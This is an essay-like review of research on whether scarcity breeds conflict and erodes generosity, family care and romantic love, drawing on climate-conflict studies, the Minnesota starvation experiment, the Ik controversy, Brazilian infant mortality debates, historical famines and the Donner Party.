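Comparisons between places are also a problem because places differ in many ways besides their food supply. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, excluded studies that compared different places, such as Norway and Nigeria. They kept or reanalysed 60 studies that compared each place with itself at different times. To combine the results, they measured weather in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the weather in a place normally varies. Roughly one year in six is more than one standard deviation hotter than average.

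Violence between individuals rose by an average of 2.3%, and conflict between groups by 11.1%, for each standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall. These increases are proportional, so a district with a 5% chance of armed conflict in a normal year would instead have a chance of about 5.6%.

Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all?*, thought this average was misleading. Most of the studies of group conflict included African countries, so they counted some of the same wars, which made the result look more precise than it was. The conflicts ranged from nonviolent land seizures to civil wars. Hsiang and colleagues had also taken only one weather measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect.

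Buhaug and colleagues repeated the analysis for civil conflicts alone, with all the main weather measures and a delay of one period between weather and conflict. The typical effect fell to 3.5%, which they could not distinguish from zero. But the range of plausible effects was wide and included large increases, so they had not shown that weather made no difference. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014) that the reanalysis contained statistical and coding errors, and that correcting them restored the original result. In *Climate and conflict* (2014), Buhaug and Nordkvelle admitted a minor coding error but stood by their objections.

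Three members of the original team have since worked with Joel Ferguson on a larger review. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one standard deviation of extra heat typically raises group conflict by about 5%, based on 47 studies, and violence between individuals by about 2%, based on 27. The estimate for group conflict is about half the earlier one and closer to the critics' 3.5%, but the researchers can now distinguish it from zero because they have many more studies. In the district with a 5% chance of conflict, that much extra heat would raise the chance to 5.25%.

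Even this isn't purely an effect of scarcity, because heat also makes people aggressive when they have plenty to eat. American baseball players retaliate more on hot days, and drivers honk more. In a Nairobi laboratory, people from politically marginalised groups were more destructive towards other players in a game when the room was hotter.

Other evidence does suggest that food and income matter. Harari and La Ferrara found that African droughts increased conflict only when they came at a time that damaged crops. Irrigation in Indonesia and a public programme that guaranteed rural jobs in India both weakened the link between poor rainfall and violence. The spread of the drought-resistant sweet potato in China made droughts less likely to set off peasant revolts. Cash payments to poor families in Mexico at first weakened the link between heat and homicide, but the link returned to its old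 strength over the next five years.

The strength of the state may matter more than local poverty. In *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (2024), Burke, Ferguson and colleagues compared how local and national prosperity changed the effect of heat on conflict in Africa from 1989 to 2019. Heat caused much less conflict in countries with a higher national income, which they took as a sign that capable governments keep the peace, as Hobbes argued.

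Severe droughts may also have effects that don't show up in an average. Justin Mankin, Sylvia Dee and colleagues studied armed conflict from 1950 to 2023 (Inside Climate News, *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*, 2026). They found that conflict became more likely during El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions, but only once the drought passed certain thresholds. Mankin considers social, political and economic conditions much stronger causes of conflict than climate.

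### Fighting in groups

Nothing in these studies resembles Hobbes's war of every person against every other. A 5% rise in conflict means slightly more frequent wars or riots, while most people in most years still live at peace with their neighbours. The fighting in Colombia and between African herders and farmers was mostly between groups, whose members must cooperate to fight well.

In the contest model, how much villages fight depends heavily on cooperation within them. Suppose each village consists of 100 families who would share the pasture equally. A family that fights for a day gives up two sacks of its own grain, while 99% of what its village gains goes to other families. If every family considers only its own interests, a village's total effort falls from *V*/(4*w*) to *V*/(4*nw*), where *n* is the number of families in the village. This reduces each village's fighting from 125 days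 to little more than one.

If the families in one village act together while those in the other remain selfish, the united village fights 100 times as much as its rival and wins about 99% of the time, with only about five days of fighting. If all 200 families fought each other and the winner kept the whole pasture, they would spend about 498 days fighting in total, compared with 250 for two united villages, and use up nearly everything the pasture was worth. A war of all against all therefore requires selfish families, but a war between villages requires families who act for their group, because selfish families hardly fight at all when their village shares its winnings.

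In this way, competition can favour attachment to one's own people, even while it makes them more dangerous to outsiders. But raiders may cooperate without affection, because they can keep the cattle they capture or because their neighbours would shun them as cowards if they stayed at home. Allen and colleagues considered whether powerful leaders had forced Californians to fight, but leadership and political organisation no longer predicted sharp wounds once the analysis accounted for the productivity of the land. This does not rule out all punishment, since neighbours can shame a coward even where there is no chief.

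*Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* connects frequent warfare with more homicide and assault within the same society. It proposes that parents train their sons to be aggressive so that they will be brave in battle, and the sons then also use violence in quarrels with neighbours. Carol Ember's more recent work, described in Anthropology News, found that food shortages and war are both associated with "tighter" societies, which have stricter rules and less tolerance for people who break them. Such a society may keep its festivals and family duties but leave little room for people who want to sing different songs or marry outside the group.

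## What hunger does to generosity

People who raid the next village may still feed each other at home. Malthus was thinking mostly of life within a community, and he expected hungry neighbours to stop helping each other. The closest thing to a controlled test of this took place in Minnesota at the end of the Second World War.

### The Minnesota experiment

The physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues wanted to learn how starvation affects people and how best to feed hungry civilians in liberated Europe. According to Science Norway's *80 years since the famous experiment*, they chose 36 healthy young men from more than 400 applicants. All were conscientious objectors who wanted to help in some way other than fighting.

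*Experimental Starvation in Man* (Keys, Brozek and colleagues, 1945) describes the experiment up to the start of refeeding. For three months the men ate about 3,150 calories a day. For the next six months they averaged 1,755, mostly from bread, potatoes, cereals, turnips and cabbage, while keeping to a fixed routine of walking and chores. The 34 who finished lost an average of 16.8 kg, or 24% of their weight. An army doctor who had seen famine in Holland and the German concentration camps that spring thought the men looked very similar to the people there.

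The men lost interest in sex early. They came to find company "too much trouble", and by the last two months ordinary social life had almost stopped. When they talked, each man talked mainly about his own weight and symptoms, or about food and farming, which some of the others bitterly resented. *The Biology of Human Starvation* (1950), the team's full report, added that joking and comradeship faded too.

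The men also studied languages, history and economics for about 25 hours a week to prepare for relief work abroad. The programme largely collapsed near the end, although their scores on intelligence tests barely changed. They could still think well when tested, but they no longer wanted to. They may have lost their desire for music too. They had a gramophone and many records, but their hearing became sharper as they starved, and many found loud noises or music distressing.

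Confinement doesn't explain much of this, because other volunteers had lived in the same laboratory for long periods without becoming nearly as withdrawn. Hunger also didn't produce the robbery and murder that Malthus first predicted. Many of the men felt urges to hit or shout at someone, but self-control and apathy held them back. They had less reason to fight than people in a real famine, since each had his own ration and nobody expected to die.

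The experiment tested whether men would stay hungry for the sake of strangers, and nearly all of them did. It didn't test whether they would share food. The researchers removed one man because of a urinary illness and dismissed another for psychological reasons. The rest kept going, though some had vivid dreams of breaking the diet and feeling terrible about it. They had promised to finish, and they could leave the building only with a companion, so generosity wasn't the only thing that kept them there. But Science Norway reports that almost all of them said decades later that they would do it again.

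Once the men had enough to eat, their psychological symptoms went away, although sexual interest was slow to return. Some soon ate normally, while others took years. Ten later said the experience had changed them permanently. Six months of severe hunger therefore suppressed these men's friendship, humour and curiosity but did not destroy those traits.

### Maslow's order of needs

The psychologist Abraham Maslow had predicted much of this two years earlier. *A Theory of Human Motivation* (Maslow, 1943) argued that human needs form a hierarchy, in which food comes before safety, and safety before love and esteem. A person who lacks everything will want food most, and his other wants will recede or vanish until he gets it. A starving man forgets the urge to write poetry, among other things, and may dismiss love and community feeling as "fripperies" because they don't fill his stomach.

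Maslow based this mainly on clinical experience rather than a study of famine, and he qualified it more than his reputation suggests. He thought such emergencies were rare in most known societies, and that judging human nature by them would give a lopsided picture. He also suspected that people who had always had enough would bear hunger best. The Minnesota volunteers may fit that description, since most had grown up well fed, though the researchers had also picked them for emotional stability.

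The theory fits the volunteers' loss of interest in sex and company well. It fits less well with their persistence, or with the several men who became obsessed with food but then rebelled because they disliked being ruled by an "animal instinct".

Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested the order of needs on a much larger scale in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup surveys of 60,865 people in 123 countries. Respondents said whether they had enough money for food and shelter, felt safe, had someone to count on, and were treated with respect. People tended to meet their basic needs first, as Maslow expected. But those who had friends and respect tended to enjoy life more, even when they were short of food or shelter. Basic needs mattered most for how people rated their lives overall, and social needs for how often they felt happy.

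This counts against the idea that poor people have no use for affection until they have eaten. It is weaker evidence about starvation, because running out of grocery money twice in a year is less severe than losing a quarter of one's body weight.

### The Ik

Writers who think scarcity destroys love often cite the Ik, a people of a few thousand who live by farming, beekeeping, hunting and gathering in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them at intervals between 1964 and 1967. In his account, they had become "the loveless people", who mistrusted their own spouses and children more than they mistrusted strangers.

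In *The Mountain People* (1972), Turnbull describes a starving girl named Adupa, whom he considered mad because she expected her parents to love her. Other children put scraps of food in her way, waited until she raised them to her mouth, and beat her. Her parents took whatever food she found and drove her out when she was hungry. Eventually they let her in, shut the entrance behind them and went away. She died inside, and when they came back they threw out her body.

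Turnbull believed that family life was one of the first things the Ik had given up to survive, and that anyone might do the same. He also believed that selfishness had become part of their culture, and he wanted the Ugandan government to round them up and scatter them in groups of about ten, without regard to kinship, so that the culture would die out. Richard Dawkins cited the Ik's "utter selfishness" in *The Selfish Gene*, and the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play about them.

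This mixes the claim that starving Ik behaved cruelly with the claim that scarcity had given them a cruel culture. If only the first is true, they should have become kind again when they had food, whereas a cruel culture should have outlasted the famine.

Turnbull's earlier work supports the first. In a 1966 chapter, quoted in a programme for the Belgrade theatre festival (Bitef, 1976), he called the Ik "a great family people" who helped each other because they liked to. At planting time they sang and laughed, and left their own fields only to see whether anyone else needed help. He later explained in a footnote that he had arrived before the famine fully set in, and might otherwise never have seen this side of them. He considered both accounts accurate.

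The linguist Bernd Heine, who did fieldwork among the Ik in February and March 1983, doubted the second account altogether. In *The Mountain People: Some Notes on the Ik of North-Eastern Uganda*, Heine (1985) wrote that the people he met were so unlike those in Turnbull's book that he sometimes felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people". He pointed out that at times more outsiders than Ik lived at Pirre, where Turnbull did most of his research. Some of Turnbull's informants on Ik life belonged to another people, the Diding'a. Heine also found evidence that the Ik had always farmed, whereas Turnbull took them for hunter-gatherers who had recently lost their way of life. He concluded that Turnbull had projected his own feelings onto the Ik.

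These are good reasons to distrust Turnbull's account of Ik culture, but weaker reasons to doubt the deaths he described, since Heine came 17 years after the famine and could not see how people had behaved during it. Still, Heine's visit limits how long any general selfishness can have lasted, especially as the Ik had gone through another famine and a cholera epidemic in 1981.

### Giving among the Ik today

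*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough test so far. The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend worked among the Ik for much of 2016 and returned in the following two years. She saw households share food, water, beer, clothing and money every day. The village of Loodoi-Lokinene had taken in a whole neighbouring village that was fleeing raids. One community had permanently adopted a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a people who often attack the Ik.

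Turnbull reported that the Ik word for "good", *marang*, referred to having food, so a good man was one with a full stomach. Townsend heard the same word in the saying *tomora maráŋ*, "it's good to share". Many Ik also believe in earth spirits. Of 60 people Townsend asked, 46 said that the spirits bring trouble to people who refuse to share, and 28 said that they reward the generous.

The team then had 120 adults from 18 villages play the dictator game, in which a player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous person. Each player got twenty coins worth a total of 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage. Thirty people played each of four versions. In the plain version, players gave away an average of 23.3%, or between four and five coins. When the instructions described the recipient as needy, the average was 27.8%, which Townsend and colleagues later corrected from 25.3%.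 That increase could easily be due to chance. Only the version that mentioned both need and the spirits clearly raised giving.

Townsend and colleagues compared the plain version with 17 similar studies, mostly from small-scale societies, where players gave 35.4% on average. From the spread of those results, they calculated that the average for the next society tested should fall between 18.9% and 51.9%. The Ik average fell inside this range, so the team concluded that the Ik were not unusually selfish. But it was in the lower part of the range, which is so wide that only an extremely stingy society would fall below it. Across all four versions, the most common choice was to give nothing, although at least half of the players gave a quarter or more.

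The Ik may be more generous than the amounts suggest. The team suggested that players keep money because cash is scarce and needed for things like medical treatment, but expect to share food. *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* (Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) makes that explanation doubtful. In that study, both Polish players and the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, treated money much as they treated food.

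Anonymity probably matters more. Ik households with grain normally share it with people they know, who can see whether they do. In many hunting and gathering societies, people also get food by asking for it or taking it, which games seldom allow. PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* reports that researchers let Hadza people in Tanzania take as well as give, and concluded that self-interest did more than spontaneous generosity to produce equality. The dictator game is therefore a poor guide to how much food passes between people in a village, and sharing is not always a sign of affection.

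The observations of daily life are better evidence against Turnbull's second claim. The Ik told Townsend that they share more in the dry season, which they call the hunger season, when the granaries run out and they have to forage. If their culture had adapted to scarcity by becoming selfish, they would share less during that season.

### Why poor people share

One Ik man told Townsend that anyone who kept his whole granary to himself would still run out in the hunger season, and then nobody would help him. Sharing works as insurance. Suppose a household needs ten sacks of grain a year and usually harvests 15, but one year in ten it harvests only five and goes short. If it pools grain with a neighbour whose bad years come independently, one good harvest and one bad one add up to 20 sacks, enough for both. They go short only when both harvests fail, about one year in a hundred.

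Sharing works only if both households keep to it. A family that gives in good years but gets nothing in bad ones would do better alone. Townsend and colleagues therefore describe sharing as a coordination problem, which sayings and beliefs about spirits can help solve. They also cite computer simulations in which herders who gave to anyone in need survived better than herders who insisted on repayment, particularly where conditions were unpredictable.

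If sharing is insurance, it should be more common in poor and risky places. In *Our Better Nature* (2018), Carol Ember and colleagues compared nonindustrial societies around the world and found that those under more stress over food generally had stronger customs of sharing food and labour beyond the household. Ember's earlier work had linked the fear of unpredictable disasters to war, so the same fear may make people more generous to neighbours and also more likely to fight outsiders. A habit of giving can help a family survive in such places, so competition need not remove it.

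A game among the Batwa of Burundi suggests that very poor people will give up money for those they trust. In *Trust-based altruism facing new contexts*, givers could hand their three units to someone they trusted directly, who might return only one, or to someone they trusted less, from whom they could count on at least two. 93% chose the person they trusted directly. More than half expected only one unit back, and nearly all the recipients returned one.

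### Tests that seem to disagree

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014), Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Benedikt Herrmann studied herders in southern Namibia who had similar cultures but lived on better or worse pasture. Each player could pay a little to destroy some of an anonymous partner's money, and gained nothing from doing so. Herders from the poorer land did this roughly twice as often. Perhaps years of competing for grass had led them to see a neighbour's gain as their own loss, though the two areas may also have differed in other ways.

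In *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms* (2021), Vojtěch Bartoš tested the same Afghan subsistence farmers in a lean season and in a time of relative plenty. They gave about as much in both, but in the lean season they were less willing to spend their own money to punish people who had shared too little. If the shortage had lasted, giving might have declined, since selfish people would have had less reason to fear punishment.

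Skipping a meal or two seems to have hardly any effect on generosity. In *Acute Hunger Does Not Always Undermine Prosociality* (2019), Jan Häusser and colleagues ran four studies with 795 people, comparing hungry and fed participants in games about sharing and cooperation. Hunger had a very small effect in simple giving games, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Its effect was indistinguishable from zero in games where each player's result depended on the others. In a fifth study, people expected hunger to make others much more selfish than it did.

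The broadest evidence on poverty, as opposed to hunger, is a meta-analysis by Junhui Wu, Daniel Balliet and colleagues, *Social Class and Prosociality* (2025), which combined several hundred studies. People of higher social class were slightly more generous and cooperative, but class explained less than 1% of the variation between individuals. On this evidence, being poor doesn't make people noticeably kinder or meaner. However, the studies compare richer and poorer members of functioning societies, and hardly any of the participants can have been starving.

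### How sharing changes as a famine gets worse

Much of the disagreement disappears if hunger's effect on generosity depends on how far the hunger has progressed. The anthropologist Robert Dirks argued that it does in *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980), after comparing reports of famines from many societies. He borrowed three stages from research on how the body responds to stress.

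In the first stage, alarm, people become restless and often share more widely than usual, though they may also protest or riot. In the second, resistance, they save their energy. They visit less, drop their obligations to friends and distant relatives, and share mainly within the household. In the third, exhaustion, the household may break up, and even parents and children may stop sharing with each other.

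The grain example shows why sharing might shrink in this order. When one harvest fails, the neighbour's surplus is enough to cover the shortfall. When drought ruins both, the two households have ten sacks between them, which can feed one of them properly or leave both half-starved. Giving is now a much greater sacrifice, and no one has a surplus to return the help. Families who would gladly share in an ordinary bad year have a reason to stop, even if they care about each other as much as before.

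Exhaustion is a second reason hungry people become less generous. The Minnesota volunteers didn't have to compete for food, but they withdrew from each other because company took effort. Following Dirks, Townsend and colleagues attribute the behavior Turnbull saw among the Ik to a loss of the physical capacity to cooperate, not to Ik culture. They compare it to cannibalism during the Irish famine of the 1840s, which nobody considers an Irish custom.

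Exhaustion cannot explain everything in Turnbull's book. The children who beat Adupa had energy to spare, and Turnbull wrote that they laughed while beating her. Either he misread or embellished what he saw, which Heine's criticisms make possible, or severe scarcity can make some people cruel as well as withdrawn. No other observer's account can settle which explanation is right.

Dirks's stages fit the rest of the evidence fairly well. Ik households that share more in the hunger season resemble people in the first stage, and Turnbull's warm chapter and his bleak book may describe the same people before and during the last stage. The Afghan farmers, who still gave but punished less, could have been near the start of the second. But Dirks drew his stages from many observers' descriptions, and real famines need not follow them in order. Relief may arrive during the second stage, and rich households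 may never leave the first. The Namibian herders do not fit well, because they were spiteful without being in a famine.

Malthus's "chilling breath of want" is thus a fair description of the late stages of a severe famine, but it describes ordinary poverty and the first bad months poorly. Even after the worst of the hunger, the change was not permanent among the Ik, who had strong customs of sharing when Townsend arrived 50 years later. Fifty years is too short for selection to have had much effect, so the recovery must have come almost entirely from people changing how they behaved.

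### Life satisfaction on very little money

Most poor people are not in a famine, and many say their lives are good. For *High Life Satisfaction Reported among Small-Scale Societies with Low Incomes* (2024), Eric Galbraith, Christopher Barrington-Leigh and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people in indigenous and other local communities at 19 sites around the world. Many had cash incomes below $1,000 a year. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their satisfaction with life 6.8 on average. Four sites averaged above 8, as high as the Scandinavian countries score in other surveys.

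Robin Hanson has used happiness among the poor to argue that life at subsistence can be well worth living. These results support him only in part. A family that grows, catches or gathers most of its food can eat well on almost no cash, so a low money income doesn't mean it lives at subsistence in Malthus's sense. People in different cultures may also use a ten-point scale differently. The survey shows that people can be satisfied without much money, but the men in Minnesota had a comfortable dormitory, a library and a good gramophone, and were miserable because they didn't have enough to eat.

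## Love and family care in famine and poverty

Turnbull believed the Ik gave up family love early in their famine. The claim is hard to test because love can mean what people feel, what they do for each other, or what they show in public, and scarcity need not affect all three. A father may love his sick son but have no money for the bus to the hospital, and a daughter may nurse her mother for a year while feeling little except irritation. Researchers can record meals, hospital visits and tears at funerals, but they have to infer feelings. Two anthropologists who worked in north-east Brazil at about the same time have disagreed about those inferences since the 1980s.

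### Mothers and dying infants in Brazil

Nancy Scheper-Hughes worked as a medic in the 1960s in Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in the sugar-growing state of Pernambuco, and returned as an anthropologist in 1982. In *(M)Other Love*, a chapter of her book *Death without Weeping* (1992), she recalls that she could easily save babies dying of diarrhoea with sugar, salt and water, but that it was harder to get mothers to help save a baby they thought doomed. Some of the babies she treated died soon after they went home. She learned to ask a mother first whether the child was worth keeping, and to stay away if the answer was no.

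She argued that where many infants die, mothers put off becoming attached to a baby until it looks likely to live. They cared for the lively babies and let some passive, sickly ones die of what she came to call "mortal neglect". She had made this argument earlier in a 1985 article and in *Infant mortality and infant care* (1984), which drew on the reproductive histories of 72 residents. In her account, these mothers' love came later in a child's life, once the worst danger had passed, and could then be intense.

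Scheper-Hughes's main example is Lordes, who at 18 lived in a lean-to of cardboard and sticks. Lordes ignored her starving son Zezinho after giving birth to a healthier baby, so Scheper-Hughes took him to a day nursery and force-fed him. By 1982 he was 17 and his mother's favourite, and when a jealous man murdered him a few years later, Lordes was mad with grief. Looking back, Lordes said she had wanted both babies to die, and that it was the only time in her life when she had no energy for anything. Her description sounds like depression or exhaustion at least as much as a custom.

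Marilyn Nations did her fieldwork in the neighbouring state of Ceará. She and Linda-Anne Rebhun replied to Scheper-Hughes in *Angels with Wet Wings Won't Fly* (1988). The title refers to a local Catholic belief that a dead baby becomes an angel, and that its mother's tears soak its wings and keep it from heaven. Mothers therefore had a loving reason not to cry. Nations and Rebhun also argued that poverty and bad hospitals, rather than indifference, kept sick babies from getting treatment.

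*Cumbered Cries* (Nations, Corlis and Feitosa, 2015) re-examined 58 interviews, most of them from 1979 to 1989, with women who had lost 103 young children between them. All the women said they had wept when they heard their child was dead. More than half had been told that a mother should not go to her child's funeral. A doctor told one woman to burn her baby's blankets, but she put them in a box in the yard and went out every day to smell them and cry.

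The interviews also describe a great deal of care. To pay for medicine, fathers sold the bicycles they rode to work and mothers sold their sewing machines. A pregnant woman named Fatima spent her last money on the bus to the city and slept standing up in the hospital corridor. Another woman, Elenice, had twins in hospital, and one of them died there. She knew she could not save the other, so she took her home to die in comfort. A visiting medic might have thought she was giving up on the baby.

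Nations has a much stronger case than Scheper-Hughes on public grief. The anthropologist Maya Mayblin thinks their accounts otherwise overlap, but she agrees that Scheper-Hughes misread the funerals, since mothers in the region normally stay away from them. In *The Madness of Mothers* (2012), Mayblin reports that people there argue about whether motherhood makes a woman love her children.

It is less clear whether some mothers withheld care. In *Infant death and interpretive violence in Northeast Brazil*, Nations found that none of 45 bereaved mothers blamed neglect for a death. But a woman who had let her baby starve would be unlikely to say so, and might not see it that way. Scheper-Hughes saw mothers turn down nearby help, which lack of access cannot easily explain. However, she published these memories of the 1960s about two or more decades later, and some of the mothers may have believed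 the baby was past saving.

In *Circumstances of post-neonatal deaths in Ceara, Northeast Brazil* (2000), a third team, Terra de Souza, Peterson and colleagues, studied how mothers sought help during the fatal illnesses of 127 infants. According to Nations and colleagues' summary of the results, 27 of the mothers, about a fifth, said that their infants were "doomed" and refused to put them in hospital. That is a substantial minority, but too few to show a general custom. Some of those babies may have been beyond help.

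Nations and colleagues also point out that infant mortality in the north-east fell from 97 per thousand births in 1980 to 23 in 2010, although they knew of no campaign to change mothers' attitudes. This is good evidence that medicine and money mattered, but it does not count much against Scheper-Hughes. If mothers hold back when they expect a baby to die, they should become attached sooner as fewer babies die.

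To settle the question, researchers would have to follow babies from birth, recording how their mothers fed and held them before anyone knew which would live. They would also have to compare weak and strong children of the same mother and offer free treatment near their homes. If mothers still took only the strong children for treatment, Scheper-Hughes would be right about care, whatever the mothers felt. Bailey, Tsui and colleagues did part of this when they followed 1,677 births in a rural community in the north-east from 1984. Survival after the first month depended largely on factors related to child care. But a mother's care also depends on her money and working hours, so this result fits both accounts.

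### When care makes little difference

The anthropologist Robert Quinlan looked for a wider pattern in *Human Parental Effort and Environmental Risk* (2007). He reasoned that danger could lead parents to give either more care or less, depending on whether the care helps.

If good care halves a child's risk of dying from diarrhoea, it saves two children in a hundred when the risk is 4% and 20 when it is 40%. But if war and epidemics then kill four-fifths of the survivors whatever their parents do, only four of those 20 survive. Care therefore does the most good at moderate levels of danger. Where parents can do little to keep a child alive, those who save their effort for other children, or for having more, may leave as many descendants as those who devote themselves to each child.

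Quinlan tested this on the standard sample of mostly preindustrial societies that the Embers used in their study of war. He measured maternal care by combining ratings of how mothers treated infants, such as how close they slept to them and how much they held them. Mothers gave less care in societies with more famine or more war. Care increased from low to moderate levels of disease and decreased at high levels. The age at which mothers weaned their children followed a similar pattern.

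This fits the theory, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The ratings describe a society's usual customs, so they cannot show what mothers did during a famine. A mother who spends all day in distant fields may hold her baby less because she needs the food, regardless of how likely the baby is to die. Food disasters and war also tend to occur in the same societies, as the Embers found, so their effects are hard to separate. Neighbouring societies often learned their customs from each other, so the sample contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Finally, Quinlan measured care rather than love, and a mother who sleeps apart from her baby because it is the custom may love it as much as any other mother does.

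If he is right, cheap medicine should increase care as well as survival. But a mother in Alto do Cruzeiro who did not know that sugar, salt and water could save her baby, or who had seen treated babies die anyway, would have had the same reason to hold back as a mother whose baby could not be saved.

### Families in famine

Historians describe famines in which some parents killed their children and others died for them. In *Bloodlands* (2010), Timothy Snyder tells of Ukrainian families in 1933 in which parents ate their children, and others in which a dying mother told her children to eat her body. Soviet courts sentenced at least 2,505 people for cannibalism in 1932 and 1933, during a famine that killed more than three million in Ukraine. Even if the actual number of cases was ten times higher, cannibalism occurred in very few of the starving families.

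Abandonment was much more common and is harder to interpret. Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* (2017) describes Ukrainian peasants who took their children to the cities and left them at railway stations or on doorsteps. The cities had rations and orphanages that the villages lacked, so this may have been the best chance the parents could give them. In earlier centuries, parents in France and Italy often left more babies at foundling homes when bread was expensive. Some left a token or a note so that they could reclaim the child. In many of these homes most of the babies died, which the parents may or may not have known.

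In the Bengal famine of 1943, many men left their wives and children. Paul Greenough argued in *Prosperity and Misery in Modern Bengal* (1982) that they were following a Bengali idea of duty, in which the head of the household had to survive so that the family line could start again. But some of the men who seemed to desert their families had probably gone to look for work and died before they could send anything home.

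Even when a family stays together, it is hard to judge affection by who eats what. A parent who eats first may be selfish, or may know that small children will not survive long without someone to find them food. Equal shares can also be deadly, because a sick child may need much more than healthy siblings do. Nations and colleagues quote a study of a food crisis in Niger that called vulnerable children "victims of non-discrimination".

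Fabian Drixler's *Mabiki* (2013) shows that farming families in eastern Japan killed many newborns between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, in ordinary years as well as in famines. They often thought of this as sending the baby back before it had fully joined the human world, and as responsible behaviour towards the children they kept. Scheper-Hughes similarly heard people in Brazil describe frail infants as visitors who had gone back where they came from. In both places, people seem to have distinguished babies they had accepted into the family from those they had not, and to have cared deeply about the ones they had accepted.

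Lydia Ginzburg, a literary critic who lived through the siege of Leningrad, described a family in which care continued after tenderness had gone. In her lightly fictional *A Story of Pity and Cruelty*, a man shares his food with his elderly aunt but shouts at her while he does it. After she dies, he is tormented by remorse.

Histories of famine show that severe hunger breaks up some families while others stay together until everyone is dead, but the records don't reliably show how common each outcome was. Police and courts recorded murders and abandoned children, but not a mother giving away her soup. Survivors' accounts probably overrepresent family care, because children whose parents kept all the food were less likely to live to write about it.

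### Kin in the Donner Party

The records are good enough to count deaths in one small group, a party of emigrants to California. Snow trapped them in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47 with too little food, and some of them ate the dead. *Epidemiology of disaster. The Donner Party (1846-1847)* (1994) reports that 42 of the 90 members died and that 72 of the 90 were travelling with relatives.

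The archaeologist Donald Grayson analysed the Donner Party deaths in 1990. The Seattle Times' *Donner Party Deaths Show Women Are Hardier* (1991) reports that about 56% of the males in his count died, compared with 29% of the females. Women and girls aged 5 to 50 who belonged to large families were the most likely to survive. According to The Storm King's *Donner Party*, a popular history, every bachelor over 21 died, and the four grown men who survived the camps were all fathers.

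This pattern would be expected if family care saved lives, since relatives can share food, keep a fire going and nurse each other. But the bachelors differed from the fathers in other ways. Many were hired hands who owned no cattle, and young men did the most exhausting work on the trail. Family members also tended to live or die together because they shared a cabin and a supply of meat. All nine members of the Breen family survived, which makes large families look safer, but their survival amounts to one instance of luck or good management. Grayson later compared the party with two companies of Mormon emigrants who pulled their goods to Utah in handcarts and lost about 200 people to early winter storms. According to University of Utah Press, his book attributes the pattern of deaths largely to biology, and age mattered a great deal.

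Some members of the Donner Party also died because they would not abandon others. Tamsen Donner could have left with the rescuers who took her three daughters, but she stayed with her dying husband and did not survive. Charles Stanton, a bachelor with no relatives in the party, had reached safety in California but went back over the mountains with food for the others. He died that December trying to lead some of them out.

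### Romantic love in poor societies

Many anthropologists used to think that romantic love was a Western invention, or a luxury. *Love and Structure* quotes Ralph Linton, who suspected in 1936 that people capable of Hollywood-style love were about as rare as people who have real epileptic fits, and that the rest were imitating them. Others assumed that peasants' hard lives left no time for romance and that only the ruling class had it, according to *Responsibility vs Desire*, a press report on the research that challenged this view.

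In *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, Jankowiak and Fischer (1992) searched ethnographers' accounts of 166 cultures for signs of passionate love, which they distinguished from simple lust. They found at least one good sign in 147 cultures, or 89%, such as a love song, a couple who eloped because they loved each other, or a person describing their own longing. Jankowiak thought that in most of the other 19, the ethnographers had failed to notice passionate love or ask about it.

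Most of these societies were poor by modern standards, so the study is strong evidence that chronic poverty does not abolish romantic love. It cannot show how common love was, because a culture would count as a yes whether hardly anyone or nearly everyone fell in love. If only one person in 50 ever did, a village of 500 would still contain ten such people, and an ethnographer who stayed for a year would probably hear about at least one of them. The study also provides little evidence about famine, and the Minnesota volunteers lost interest in sex within months.

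People differ much more in how they act on love than in whether they feel it. Fischer told The World, in *Does the West have a monopoly on romantic love?* (2014), that people everywhere feel romantic love but do not necessarily act on it, since in many places families arrange marriages and passion can interfere with these arrangements. PsyPost's *Researchers find romantic kissing is not the norm in most cultures* reports that romantic kissing is absent from most cultures and more common in complex, stratified societies. Using kissing to measure love would therefore wrongly suggest that people in simpler societies love less.

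Marrying for love depends partly on how families live. Earlier studies of non-industrial societies found it less common where couples set up house away from both sets of parents. This is puzzling because such couples rely on each other more, which would seem to favor marrying for love. De Munck, Korotayev and Ustyuzhanin (2023) address the puzzle in *Love, Marriage, Family Organization and the Puzzle of Neolocality in Non-Industrial Societies*. A rise in love matches may therefore come from a change in household customs rather than from people having more to eat.

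### Love in literature

The best evidence that prosperity increases romantic love comes from old stories. In *The cultural evolution of love in literary history* (2022), Nicolas Baumard and colleagues measured how often love appears in narrative fiction. Their collection covers 19 regions and 77 periods over 3,800 years, according to an ENS interview with Baumard, *Why is our love for love growing?* (2022). Love became more prominent in European, Chinese, Arabic, Persian, Indian and Japanese literature during medieval and early modern times. It was more common in the fiction of more developed economies.

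Love stories might also have become popular first and changed people's habits in ways that made them richer, or something else might have caused both the stories and the wealth. To check, Baumard and colleagues used the heavy plough, which spread through medieval Europe and raised harvests most where the soil was heavy clay. The clay was there long before anyone wrote romances, so it makes a fairly good natural experiment. They compared the increase in love stories between regions that gained a lot from the plough and regions that gained little. For example, if the share of stories about love rose by 30 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, they would attribute the extra 20 points to the plough.

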